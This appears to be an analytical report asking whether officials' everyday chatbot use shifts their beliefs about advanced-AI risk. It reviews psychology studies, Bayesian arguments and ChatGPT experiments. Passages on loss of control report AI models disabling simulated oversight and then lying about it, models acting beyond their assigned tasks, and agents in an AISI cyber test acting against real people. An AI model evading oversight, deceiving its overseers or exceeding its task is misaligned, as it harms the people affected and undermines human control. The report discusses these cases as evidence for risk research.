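# Does everyday use of AI tools change policymakers' beliefs about AI risk?

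## The question and the terms it turns on

Policymakers now use AI chatbots in their own work while they decide how governments should regulate AI. Some take the dangers of the technology very seriously and some do not, and it is unclear whether this difference is related to their use of the tools. In this report, "policymaker" and "official" both mean an elected legislator, a member of a legislator's staff, or a civil servant or appointee who shapes policy. "Everyday use" means regular hands-on use of general chatbots and assistants for ordinary work or private tasks.

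Two members of the US Congress illustrate the puzzle. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, said in Business Insider's *Politicians are slowly but surely starting to try out AI for themselves*, "I use it, despite the fact that I think it's going to destroy us." Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, that he did not think he had ever used AI. In a later statement he compared AI to heroin, saying that nobody needs to take heroin to know it needs regulating.

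Murphy uses AI and still fears it, which suggests that using it doesn't reliably calm people down. Pallone wants AI reined in though he hasn't tried it, which suggests that people can see a danger in it without using it. Some of their colleagues disagree about whether overseeing AI requires using it. One House Democrat told Otterbein and colleagues that anyone overseeing AI has to be a regular user, while Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia thinks that reading about it and trusting his own judgment is enough.

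### What officials use

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which developers train on enormous amounts of text until it can continue a passage plausibly, and then train further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are the best-known chatbots. An assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot puts the same kind of model inside email or a word processor. An agent takes a goal and carries out the steps itself, such as running code or visiting websites.

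Officials mostly use these tools for office work. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes members and aides using them to write speeches, sort constituents' mail, draft amendments and prepare questions for hearings. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives across Alabama. One press secretary asked Claude for the names of reporters in a town she did not know. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*, Senator Angus King recounts using Claude to check wind and solar capacity during a hearing. The failures these users encounter are mostly small, such as a clumsy paragraph or a bill that does not exist.

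Officials also use different tools from the ones the safety debate is mainly about. The Senate's administrators cleared ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for official work in a memo that appears in full in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*. But *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices are not allowed to use any of the more advanced tools at the center of the regulatory talks. Everyday use can therefore change a senator's view of advanced AI only through spillover, meaning that the senator applies a view formed about one tool to AI in general or to future AI. Spillover may well happen, but it needs separate evidence.

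### Advanced-AI risk

Advanced-AI risk is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from highly capable AI. It includes both catastrophic misuse and loss of human control. A standard example of catastrophic misuse is a criminal who uses AI to create and spread a disease that kills most people on Earth (also given in Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report surveys the science and has advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations.

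Some experts fear loss of control mainly because developers train AI systems rather than programming their behavior line by line, and cannot fully predict what the systems will learn. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one during training but not afterwards. Researchers call a system "misaligned" when its behavior conflicts with what people intended.

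A misaligned system becomes a worry when it can make long plans, recognize when it is being tested and hide what it is doing. Such a system might resist correction, because correction would get in the way of its goal. Bengio and colleagues list three things that would all have to be present: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a setting that gives the system the access to do so. In laboratory tests that produced crude versions of this behavior, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it.

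In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems still fell well short of what loss of control would require. The argument has since become more heated. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some of their models had acted on their own, beyond their assigned tasks. In September, according to Veiga, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

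*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, where a system works against oversight, from a slower, passive loss of control, where people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or because competitors are doing the same. An official who relies on a chatbot is, in a very small way, taking part in passive loss of control, whatever he or she believes about the active kind.

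Other experts find all this implausible. Some doubt that AI will ever have the necessary abilities, and some expect monitoring to catch the problem in time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a careful version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable but deny that capability has to turn into power. Engineers already know many ways to control a complicated system, including audits before release, monitoring during use, circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a threshold, and limiting its access to what its job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, so the market, helped by regulation, will push companies to control it.

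The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control is enough if an AI system's goals are wrong. Whether it is enough depends in large part on how much more capable AI becomes than the people controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people using AI, and if they are right, ordinary safeguards look much more promising. Drafting a press release with Copilot gives an official almost no evidence about whether they are right.

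Expert estimates of AI risk vary widely. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

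The answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. The same panel also considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median member of the public gave it 35%. Someone could consistently answer "probably" to this question and "almost certainly not" to the one about a tenth of humanity. A study that asks officials whether AI is "risky" doesn't show which of these events they had in mind, or whether they were thinking of something else, such as their jobs.

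### Three outcomes that studies run together

A study in this area might measure three things: beliefs about the risk from advanced AI, general attitude to AI (whether a person expects it to do more good or harm overall), and support for regulation (whether a person wants government to limit or oversee it). These are separate, though people often treat them as a single scale from enthusiasm to worry. Using a chatbot could change one without changing the others.

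A legislative aide could have a very favorable general attitude toward AI, expecting it to cure diseases and make most people richer, and still put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%, which is high. She could also oppose a licensing bill because she thinks the agency in charge would enforce it badly and that less careful foreign companies would gain. Narayanan and Kapoor in fact hold a different mix of views. They think loss of control can be prevented by fairly ordinary means, but they still want safety regulation where market incentives fall short.

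Polls of the public have the same ambiguity. Gizmodo's *Elizabeth Warren Finally Used ChatGPT* cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of respondents wanted government to regulate AI even if that slowed the industry's growth, and a Pew survey in which 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next two decades. These figures measure support for regulation and general attitude, not how many people expect a catastrophe. Respondents may want regulation because they worry about electricity bills, children, fraud or their own wages.

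When Murphy says AI will "destroy us", he may mean that it will ruin American society while humans remain in control of it. In a June 2025 essay, he warned of mass job loss and social upheaval, according to Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, and NOTUS describes his push for strict rules as a way to protect children from loneliness, sexual abuse and self-harm. Pallone calls the technology dangerous in his statement but does not name the danger. Both men clearly support regulation, but it is much less clear what either believes about loss of control, and counting them as evidence on it would be a guess.

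### Why a gap between users and non-users proves little

Suppose a researcher surveys 200 congressional aides. Half use a chatbot every day, and half never use one.

| Group | Aides | Worried about advanced AI before chatbots arrived | Worried now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Non-users | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The middle column shows that the people who went on to use chatbots were already less concerned than the others before anyone had one, and nobody's view has changed since. A researcher who had only the last column, where 30% of users and 50% of non-users are concerned, could wrongly conclude that using a chatbot makes people less worried. This is the problem of selection, in which people who choose to use AI already differed from those who do not. Age, technical training or party might explain the gap.

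Sometimes beliefs about AI risk affect whether people use AI, a problem called reverse causation. The worried aides in the table may have avoided chatbots because they were worried. Worry can also lead people to try AI. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Business Insider that he tried ChatGPT because he had held so many hearings on it that he felt he should at least see how it worked. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has warned loudly about AI, also thinks people need to get a sense of the technology to understand it. If enough worried legislators behave like Hawley and Sanders, users will look more worried than non-users, and a careless reader will conclude that use raises concern. The two patterns can also cancel out, so the lack of a gap in a survey doesn't prove that use has no effect.

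Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 users had been worried at the start, with the other figures unchanged. Then 10 points of today's 20-point gap existed before they began using AI tools, and the other 10 opened up afterward. That would be a reason to suspect that use lowers concern, though something else could have lowered the users' concern in the meantime.

A randomised experiment deals with this most directly. The researcher tosses a coin for each aide to decide who gets a chatbot and who goes without. With enough people, the two groups should be alike in age, party and prior worry about AI, so a later difference in belief beyond what chance would produce is an effect of having been given the chatbot. The result holds for those people, that tool and that length of time. A month with a chatbot may affect beliefs quite differently from five years with one, and it is getting difficult to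 find people who have never used one.

In a panel survey, the same people answer the same questions more than once. The results would fill the middle column of the table, so they can show whether users' beliefs changed after they began using AI tools or were different all along. A panel survey cannot rule out that something else led to both the use and the change in beliefs at the same time. For example, an aide assigned to an AI bill might start using Claude and attending briefings on AI safety in the same week.

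A single survey can show how common a belief is and how much users and non-users differ when it is taken. Researchers can adjust for differences in age or education, but only if the survey asked about them. A single survey also cannot show whether people began using AI tools before or after they formed the belief.

Interviews are good for learning why people changed their minds and in what order things happened. In Hawley's account, the hearings came before the chatbot, and a table of percentages would not have shown that. But people are often wrong about what changed their minds, and politicians talk to reporters with voters in mind. Interviews are also a poor way to estimate how common something is. More than two dozen members of Congress and governors told Otterbein and colleagues that they had rarely or never used AI, which shows that there are such people in senior positions but not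 what share of Congress they make up.

No published study of any of these kinds appears to measure both an official's own use of AI and that same official's belief about advanced-AI risk. Any answer therefore has to rely on partial evidence, most of which has one of two limits. Experiments on ordinary people can establish cause, but they don't show that a senator or a civil servant would react the same way. Surveys of civil servants cover the right people, but if they measure only whether respondents like the tools, beliefs about catastrophe still have to be inferred from that general attitude.

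## Why using AI might lower, raise or not change the sense of risk

Psychologists have long studied how contact with a thing changes people's feelings about it. Some of their findings suggest that an official who uses a chatbot every day will come to worry less about AI, some suggest more worry, and some suggest little change. The classic studies did not involve AI or officials, and many of the participants were students, so they are useful mainly for working out what to look for.

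### Why use might lower concern

People tend to like things more after meeting them often. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) proposed that repeated exposure is enough by itself to improve a person's attitude to something. "Mere" exposure means only that the person can perceive the thing, which doesn't have to be useful or pleasant. The paper begins with a news story about a student who attended a class at Oregon State University for two months inside a big black bag. According to the professor, the other students were hostile at first, then curious, and finally friendly.

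For some of his evidence, Zajonc asked 100 college students which word in each of 154 pairs of opposites had the more favorable meaning. In all but 28 pairs, the word most students chose was also the more common one in print. People may write more about things they like, so Zajonc also drew on experiments that varied how often people saw nonsense words and symbols. Seeing them more often improved people's ratings of them. Other researchers have since replicated the effect many times.

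The mere-exposure effect predicts that officials will like a chatbot more simply because they see it often. But using a chatbot also involves successes and failures, such as a finished memo or a wasted afternoon, which have their own effects. Officials could also come to like a chatbot without believing that AI is safe.

Using AI might lower policymakers' sense of risk through the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge something by their overall feeling that it is good or bad. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) argues that people often judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology this way. If they like it, they judge its benefits to be high and its risks low. An aide who finds that Claude saves her an hour a day has learned only about its benefits, but the theory predicts that she will also lower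 her estimate of the risks.

Finucane and colleagues tested this on about 210 students at the University of Oregon, who rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales before and after reading a short paragraph about each. Each paragraph covered only risks or only benefits. Among students who read that nuclear power has a good safety record, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and the average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph did not mention benefits. Paragraphs about high benefits also lowered the risk ratings. However, when a paragraph changed a student's rating of the attribute it described (risk or benefit), the other rating moved in the predicted direction only 45% of the time. It did not change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two later studies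 that replicated the original finding with samples large enough to detect the effect reliably.

In another experiment, with 54 Australian students, the link between high benefit and low risk was stronger when the students had about five seconds to answer. Officials often answer questions in a hurry, so their feelings about a chatbot may affect a remark to a reporter more than a considered report. The heuristic also works in reverse, so an aide who strongly dislikes Copilot should judge AI to be riskier. In both experiments, though, students rated how risky a technology was for society in general, which is closer to a general attitude than to a belief about loss of control.

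Paul Slovic found that two qualities of a hazard largely shape how the public sees it. One is dread, which covers lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. The other is how unknown the hazard is, meaning new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. Daily use should make AI feel less unknown, but in Slovic's surveys dread was much more closely related to how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Using ChatGPT for a year doesn't change how deadly an AI-designed plague would be. It might still reduce dread a little by giving people a feeling of control, since a chatbot stops when the user closes the window.

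Experience can also mislead people about rare events. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel choices between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half read the odds. The others could press two buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, before choosing one to play for real. In one problem, one option always cost 3 points, and the other cost 32 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Only 36% of the students who had read the odds risked the 32-point loss, compared with 72% of those who had learned by pressing the buttons.

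This was partly because the students stopped early. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. Hertwig and colleagues compare this to a disagreement between parents and doctors over a vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. A parent who reads that figure may well worry, while a doctor who has vaccinated hundreds of children and never seen a seizure may not. An official who uses a chatbot is more like the doctor, and one who reads a report about AI risk is more like the parent.

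Researchers disagree about why this happens. Some think the students were unlucky in what they sampled, in which case telling them the true odds should fix the problem. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that sampling error is not the whole explanation. Other experiments support this view. When people know the odds and choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the sure loss at first but switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback. If officials respond similarly, a briefing on AI risk might influence them much less after a few uneventful weeks with the tools. However, the students were sampling the same gamble they would later play, while an official drafting letters is not sampling AI catastrophes.

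Unlike the button-pressers, who could miss a danger because they never saw it, the people the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied saw a danger and got used to it. In 1986, rubber seals in the space shuttle Challenger's boosters failed in cold weather, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers knew about the seals, and examined each returning shuttle and patched the problem. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the seals as an acceptable risk. Vaughan had expected to find that managers knowingly broke the rules, but the records showed that NASA had consistently followed its own process for making decisions.

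She called this the normalization of deviance. University of Chicago Press' *The Normalization of Deviance* describes it as people slowly reclassifying "not okay" circumstances as "okay". A legislative office might hold a meeting and write a new rule the first time a chatbot invents a court case, but barely react by the tenth. Even officials who never use AI tools could similarly get used to news of AI agents exceeding their instructions. Vaughan's study covers a single organization, so it can't show how common normalization is. But it does show that normalization can happen among experts whose mistakes can kill people, so legislators are probably susceptible too.

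### Why use might raise concern

An official who tries a chatbot may be surprised by how much it can do. Suppose a committee aide asks it to compare two long bills, expecting a poor answer, and gets a good one in 20 seconds. She has learned that she was underestimating AI, and she may reasonably wonder whether she has underestimated it in other ways.

The closest evidence comes from employees of AI companies rather than policymakers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that recent breakthroughs at the two companies have shocked their researchers, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. So familiarity with AI doesn't calm everyone. But these employees work with much stronger models than policymakers do and also see the results of safety tests, so surprise may explain only part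 of their concern.

Surprise also depends on what a person expected. An official who has just read that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and then watches a chatbot get a bill number wrong, will be surprised that AI is less capable than they thought. The effect of surprise probably fades as people get used to each new ability. Surprise at what a tool can do could even lower concern, because an impressed official may like the tool more, and the affect heuristic would then lead them to judge the risk to be lower.

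Errors are the other obvious reason that using AI might raise concern. In the button experiment, when the rare outcome was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the option that could produce it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for students who had seen it at least as often as expected. Hertwig and colleagues also found signs that people give extra weight to the most recent outcomes. An aide whose chatbot invented a court case last week should therefore be warier than one whose chatbot did so a year ago.

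An aide who finds that an AI tool has invented a court case could reasonably conclude that something so unreliable is not about to take over the internet. She could also reasonably conclude that companies which cannot stop their products from making things up will struggle to control more powerful ones. Such errors will most likely make officials worry about reliability, and perhaps want stricter rules on government use, without changing their views on catastrophic risk in any predictable direction.

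### Why use might change nothing, or push people apart

People tend not to connect their personal experience to politics unless news coverage or political leaders make the link. For example, political scientists have found that voters' opinions of the national economy affect their votes more than their own finances do. *Connecting the Personal and the Political* (Mutz, 2012) argues that political judgments depend heavily on perceptions of collective experience, which the media help to form.

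A legislator could therefore think of ChatGPT as office software and AI policy as national security, and never connect them. His opinion of the tool might improve a great deal without changing his opinion of the risk. Officials may be more likely than voters to connect the two, since relating everyday life to policy is a large part of their job and anecdotes are useful in speeches. If Mutz is right, their own experience is most likely to affect their views when a hearing or a news story invites them to treat it as evidence.

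Familiarity may also have no effect on the sense of risk and only appear to, because people who already favor a technology are more likely to get to know it. This question arose with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In polls, the few people who claimed to know much about it were also much more likely to think that its benefits outweighed its risks. Many observers inferred that the public would view it more favorably as awareness grew. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), by Dan Kahan and colleagues, calls this the "familiarity hypothesis" and tests it.

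Some of the experiment's 1,862 participants received balanced information about the risks and benefits of nanotechnology, and others received none. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) reports that the information had different effects on people with different values, whereas the familiarity hypothesis predicts that the informed group as a whole would become more favorable. Those with pro-commerce values tended to see the benefits as outweighing the risks, while those with egalitarian values tended to move the other way. People with pro-commerce values were also more likely to have already heard of nanotechnology. As Kahan explained in ISHN's *Study examines perceptions of nanotechnology safety*, people who like technology tend to learn about new technologies before others do, and those reading the polls "have been confusing cause with effect."

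The nanotechnology study is good evidence that a link between familiarity and approval can be entirely misleading. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the participants read about nanotechnology and did not use it. People can easily interpret two paragraphs to fit their values, but may find that harder after watching a program work for an hour. It also isn't obvious which values would divide people over AI, given that Hawley and Sanders are both prominent critics of it. Still, the result is a reason to look beyond averages, because if using AI makes half of a legislature more worried and the other half less worried by the same amount, a study that reports only the average will find no effect.

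### What harmless use proves

Officials who use a chatbot every day without trouble may feel they have a lot of evidence that AI is safe. Two calculations show that this experience proves little, even about the safety of that chatbot.

Suppose a chatbot has a serious fault that strikes at random once in every 1,000 uses, and an aide uses it 500 times in a year, or about twice per working day. Among 100 such aides, about 61 would never encounter the fault that year (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61), 30 would encounter it once and 9 more than once. Most of them would therefore think the tool was flawless, and the rest would see a fault rate at least double the true one. Sharing their experiences would help them correct these impressions, but people rarely report that nothing went wrong.

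Suppose an aide has used the tool 1,000 times without seeing a fault. If the true fault rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. So she can rule out, with 95% confidence, any fault rate above roughly 3 in 1,000. In general, the upper bound after *n* uses without a fault is about 3/*n*. To lower it to one in a million, she would need about three million such uses, or 6,000 years at 500 uses a year.

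Both calculations make assumptions that favor the aide. They assume that every use carries the same risk, although companies keep replacing the model behind the product. They also assume that she notices every fault, but a false sentence is easy to miss when it is fluent.

More importantly, they concern faults in the tool she is using. Advanced-AI risk mostly concerns systems that she is not using, many of which don't exist yet. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much her experience should count:

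new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that future AI systems will be catastrophically dangerous. She then has a year of harmless chats with AI. The chance of such a year might be 99% if future systems will be safe and 98% if they will be dangerous, because in the second case she might have seen a few early signs of trouble. Multiplying her original odds by 98/99 barely changes them, so her estimate falls from 10% to 9.9%.

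People who fear loss of control don't expect a chatbot to do anything terrible while it drafts a press release, so a policy aide's year of harmless use is almost as likely in a dangerous future as in a safe one. For that year to halve her odds of a dangerous future, it would have to be twice as likely in a safe one. Pessimists would need to have predicted that chatbots would harm about half of all such aides this year, and they did not. Her experience is also weak evidence about misuse, because an aide who never asks for help with a pathogen doesn't find out what the tool would give to someone who did.

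After the first few dozen chats, a policymaker knows roughly how an AI tool behaves, and the next 400 mostly repeat what she already knows, so they should change her estimate of AI risk very little. If each chat were instead a fresh test of whether future AI is dangerous, small effects could add up. For example, if each of 500 chats multiplied her odds by 0.999, her estimate would fall from 10% to about 6%.

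She may not keep her estimate at 9.9%, however. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief, and people can become calmer for bad reasons. If using AI does make officials much less worried about catastrophe, liking the tools or habit is a more plausible explanation than anything they learned from a year of harmless chats.

### What users do not see

Ordinary users never see much of the evidence about danger. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the sources think the problem is fixable, while others think companies should stop training new models altogether. Anonymous accounts deserve some caution, but the companies' replies did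 not amount to a denial. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead."

Government testers have also found reasons for concern. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) covers models that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested before their release. It tracks the properties that allow people to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, and reports that many are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

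AISI describes an incident in its own testing in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During a test of hacking ability, the testers gave agents internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. An official who asks Copilot to summarize an email would not see anything like this, because the tool is not given that kind of task or access.

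According to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their systems. The public can use a model only after that stage, and only if the company releases it. If companies hold back the models that behave worst, users will get well-behaved models whether or not badly behaved ones exist. A pleasant experience with a public chatbot is therefore even weaker evidence about unreleased models.

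The findings of insiders and testers are evidence of risk because they are more likely if advanced AI is dangerous than if it is safe. They don't prove that a catastrophe is likely, since a model that is hard to control in a test may turn out to be manageable with better methods. A harmless chat is about equally likely whether advanced AI is dangerous or safe, so an official would learn more about the risk from an afternoon of reading test results than from a year of using a chatbot.

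### What use can teach

A good reply to this argument is that people who have used chatbots for several years have watched them improve, and the pace of improvement is relevant evidence, particularly in the dispute between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics. People who say that officials must use AI to oversee it may have something like this in mind.

Bayes' rule supports the reply. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress will be rapid and a 70% chance that it will be slow. Over a year, he notices that his AI assistant has gone from tidying his paragraphs to doing a day's research by itself. If he thinks such a jump is twice as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, he should raise his 30% to about 46%. If he also accepts the median expert's figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, a 2% chance of catastrophe under slow progress and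 10% under rapid progress, his overall estimate should rise from 4.4% to 5.7%. This increase is modest, but it is much larger than the decrease produced by a year of harmless chats.

How much an official learns about AI progress from using a chatbot depends on what they ask it to do. Chatbots could already write a decent thank-you letter several years ago, so an official who uses them only for letters will see hardly any progress and may conclude that AI has stalled. An official who keeps giving them harder work will notice much more progress. Both see only released models, so they will tend to underestimate how far the technology has come. Officials could also learn about the pace of progress from published tests without using a chatbot, but seeing one do part of their own job is probably more convincing than reading test results.

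Several of these mechanisms would change worry in the same direction, so a study that measures only whether users become more or less worried can't distinguish between them. Each mechanism also has other implications that a researcher could check.

| Mechanism | Predicted effect on concern about AI | Observation that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Lower | Officials warm to a tool that they see constantly but get no use from |
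| AI feels less unknown | Slightly lower | Officials say AI is more familiar, but dread it as much as before |
| Affect heuristic | Lower if they like the tool, higher if they dislike it | Judged risk moves with liking, most of all in hurried answers |
| Underweighting of rare events | Lower until a serious fault occurs | Among equally heavy users, those who happen to have met no serious fault are calmer |
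| Normalization | Lower | Each new incident gets a weaker reaction, even from colleagues who don't use AI |
| Surprise at abilities | Higher, then fading | Concern jumps after an unexpected feat, especially among those who expected least |
| Sight of errors | Higher about reliability, unclear about advanced-AI risk | Concern rises soon after an error, and officials give unreliability as the reason |
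| Experience stays separate from politics | None | Opinions of the tool change but policy views don't, until a hearing or news story links them |
| Prior values | Little on average | The same tool moves officials with different values in opposite directions |
| Learning the pace of progress | Higher if progress looks fast, lower if it looks stalled | Risk beliefs move only when officials also change their forecasts of what AI will be able to do |

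## Experiments that gave people AI to use

A few researchers have tested how AI affects people's views by choosing at random who uses it. In the most relevant trial, people who had just done work with ChatGPT were about 10 percentage points less likely than others to call AI a serious threat to humanity. In a smaller trial, people who chatted with a bot became less afraid of that bot, but not of more speculative kinds of AI. In a third trial, having an algorithm as a boss changed how people worked but not what they thought about policy. All three took place in 2023, with much weaker models than today's, and none was designed to study officials.

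### Three work tasks with ChatGPT

For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK in July 2023. They encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT for three work tasks and told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it. Participants improved a harsh, misspelled email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts on universal basic income were, and answered questions about a difficult passage adapted from a law school admission test. The best 10% in each group earned a bonus worth half the participation fee. The median participant took about 28 minutes to finish the whole survey.

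The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more negative about AI and more afraid of losing their jobs, but neither happened. The table gives the share of each group that agreed with each statement or thought it likely, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors in the paper's appendix.

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference in points (95% interval) |
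|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 (−16.3 to −4.1) |
| The government should limit the use of some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 (−14.2 to −2.4) |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 (+3.1 to +14.5) |
| Products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 (+1.4 to +13.6) |
| AI, software or a robot will replace my job within five years | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 (−7.4 to +2.0) |
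| I will lose my job within five years because my technological skills are not good enough | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 (−3.3 to +3.7) |

The ChatGPT group also supported government retraining programs more, by 0.21 points on a five-point scale (0.09 to 0.33). Their support for job guarantees and unemployment benefits rose by less, and those increases could be due to chance. So the same half hour reduced support for limiting AI while increasing support for helping workers adapt to it. Haslberger and colleagues think participants expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about people who would not.

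The result on the threat to humanity is fairly solid. The difference is 11.5 points after adjusting for age, sex, education and income, and 10.0 points without frequent ChatGPT users. One or two of the ten reported outcomes might look significant by luck, but if ChatGPT had no effect, a difference this large would appear only about once in 1,000 trials. The result on government limits is weaker and narrowly fails the strictest common correction for testing ten outcomes. The figures in the table come from the 2024 working paper. The *Journal of European Public Policy* accepted a later version, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), whose title refers to "exposure" to AI instead of "use".

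It is less clear how participants understood "a serious threat to humanity". The statement is closer to advanced-AI risk than anything else in these trials, but it doesn't mention loss of control, extinction or any other particular event. Participants' answers to the four general statements about AI also changed by similar amounts, between 7.5 and 10.2 points. This looks more like an improvement in general attitude, which the affect heuristic would predict after a pleasant experience, than a new opinion about catastrophe. If participants had learned something specific about the danger, their answers about danger should have changed more than their answers about the benefits of AI products.

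At the end, participants wrote a few sentences about what matters most in dealing with AI's effects on the labor market. Compared with the control group, the ChatGPT group wrote more about the limits of current AI and less about job losses, but the differences were only about 1.4 percentage points of the text. Both groups wrote about the same amount on ethics and safety, though a question about jobs is a poor way to bring out fears of catastrophe.

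The design has other weaknesses. The researchers asked their questions straight after the tasks, so the trial can't show whether the effect lasted. All the participants knew the study was about generative AI, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers also reduced five-point answers to agreeing or not agreeing, so a shift from mild agreement to "neither" counts the same as a complete change of mind. They did not measure attitudes beforehand, so part of the gap may have come from a change in the control group. Being told not to use ChatGPT might make people see it as a kind of cheating, or as a rival.

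The participants were also unusual in having ChatGPT accounts in the spring of 2023. The survey company YouGov asked 34,211 people that spring whether they had used ChatGPT, and only 5,350 had their own account. The researchers recruited from that group, although 23% of their participants said they never used ChatGPT. Early adopters may not resemble the rest of the country, and they are even less likely to resemble legislators.

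Most officials have degrees and professional jobs, and the appendix reports results by education and occupation. ChatGPT reduced agreement that AI threatens humanity by about 6 points among people in professional and managerial jobs and by about 16 points among everyone else. The reduction was about 12 points among graduates and 7 among non-graduates. Occupation therefore suggests a smaller effect on officials and education a larger one, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The best guess for an official is still roughly the overall 10 points, with a lot of uncertainty.

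### A short chat with a weaker result

The experiment in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) took place in April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and the others did not. Those who chatted were less afraid of the chatbot, enjoyed it more, and became more critical and realistic about what it could do.

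The researchers then tested whether the effects extended to other kinds of AI. Fear of AI fell in familiar, concrete areas such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones. Hope about what AI could do for society did not change. The lack of change in fear about speculative areas seems to contradict the 10-point drop that Haslberger and colleagues found three months later, if advanced-AI risk counts as speculative, as it surely did for most people in April 2023.

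The contradiction may not be real, because Schmidt and colleagues had too few participants to detect a modest effect reliably. Their failure to find an effect is therefore only weak evidence that there was none. The drop in the UK trial was between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average. If Schmidt and colleagues split their participants evenly, with 110 in each group, and chatting changed people's views about distant dangers by that amount, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant result only between a third and a half of the time.

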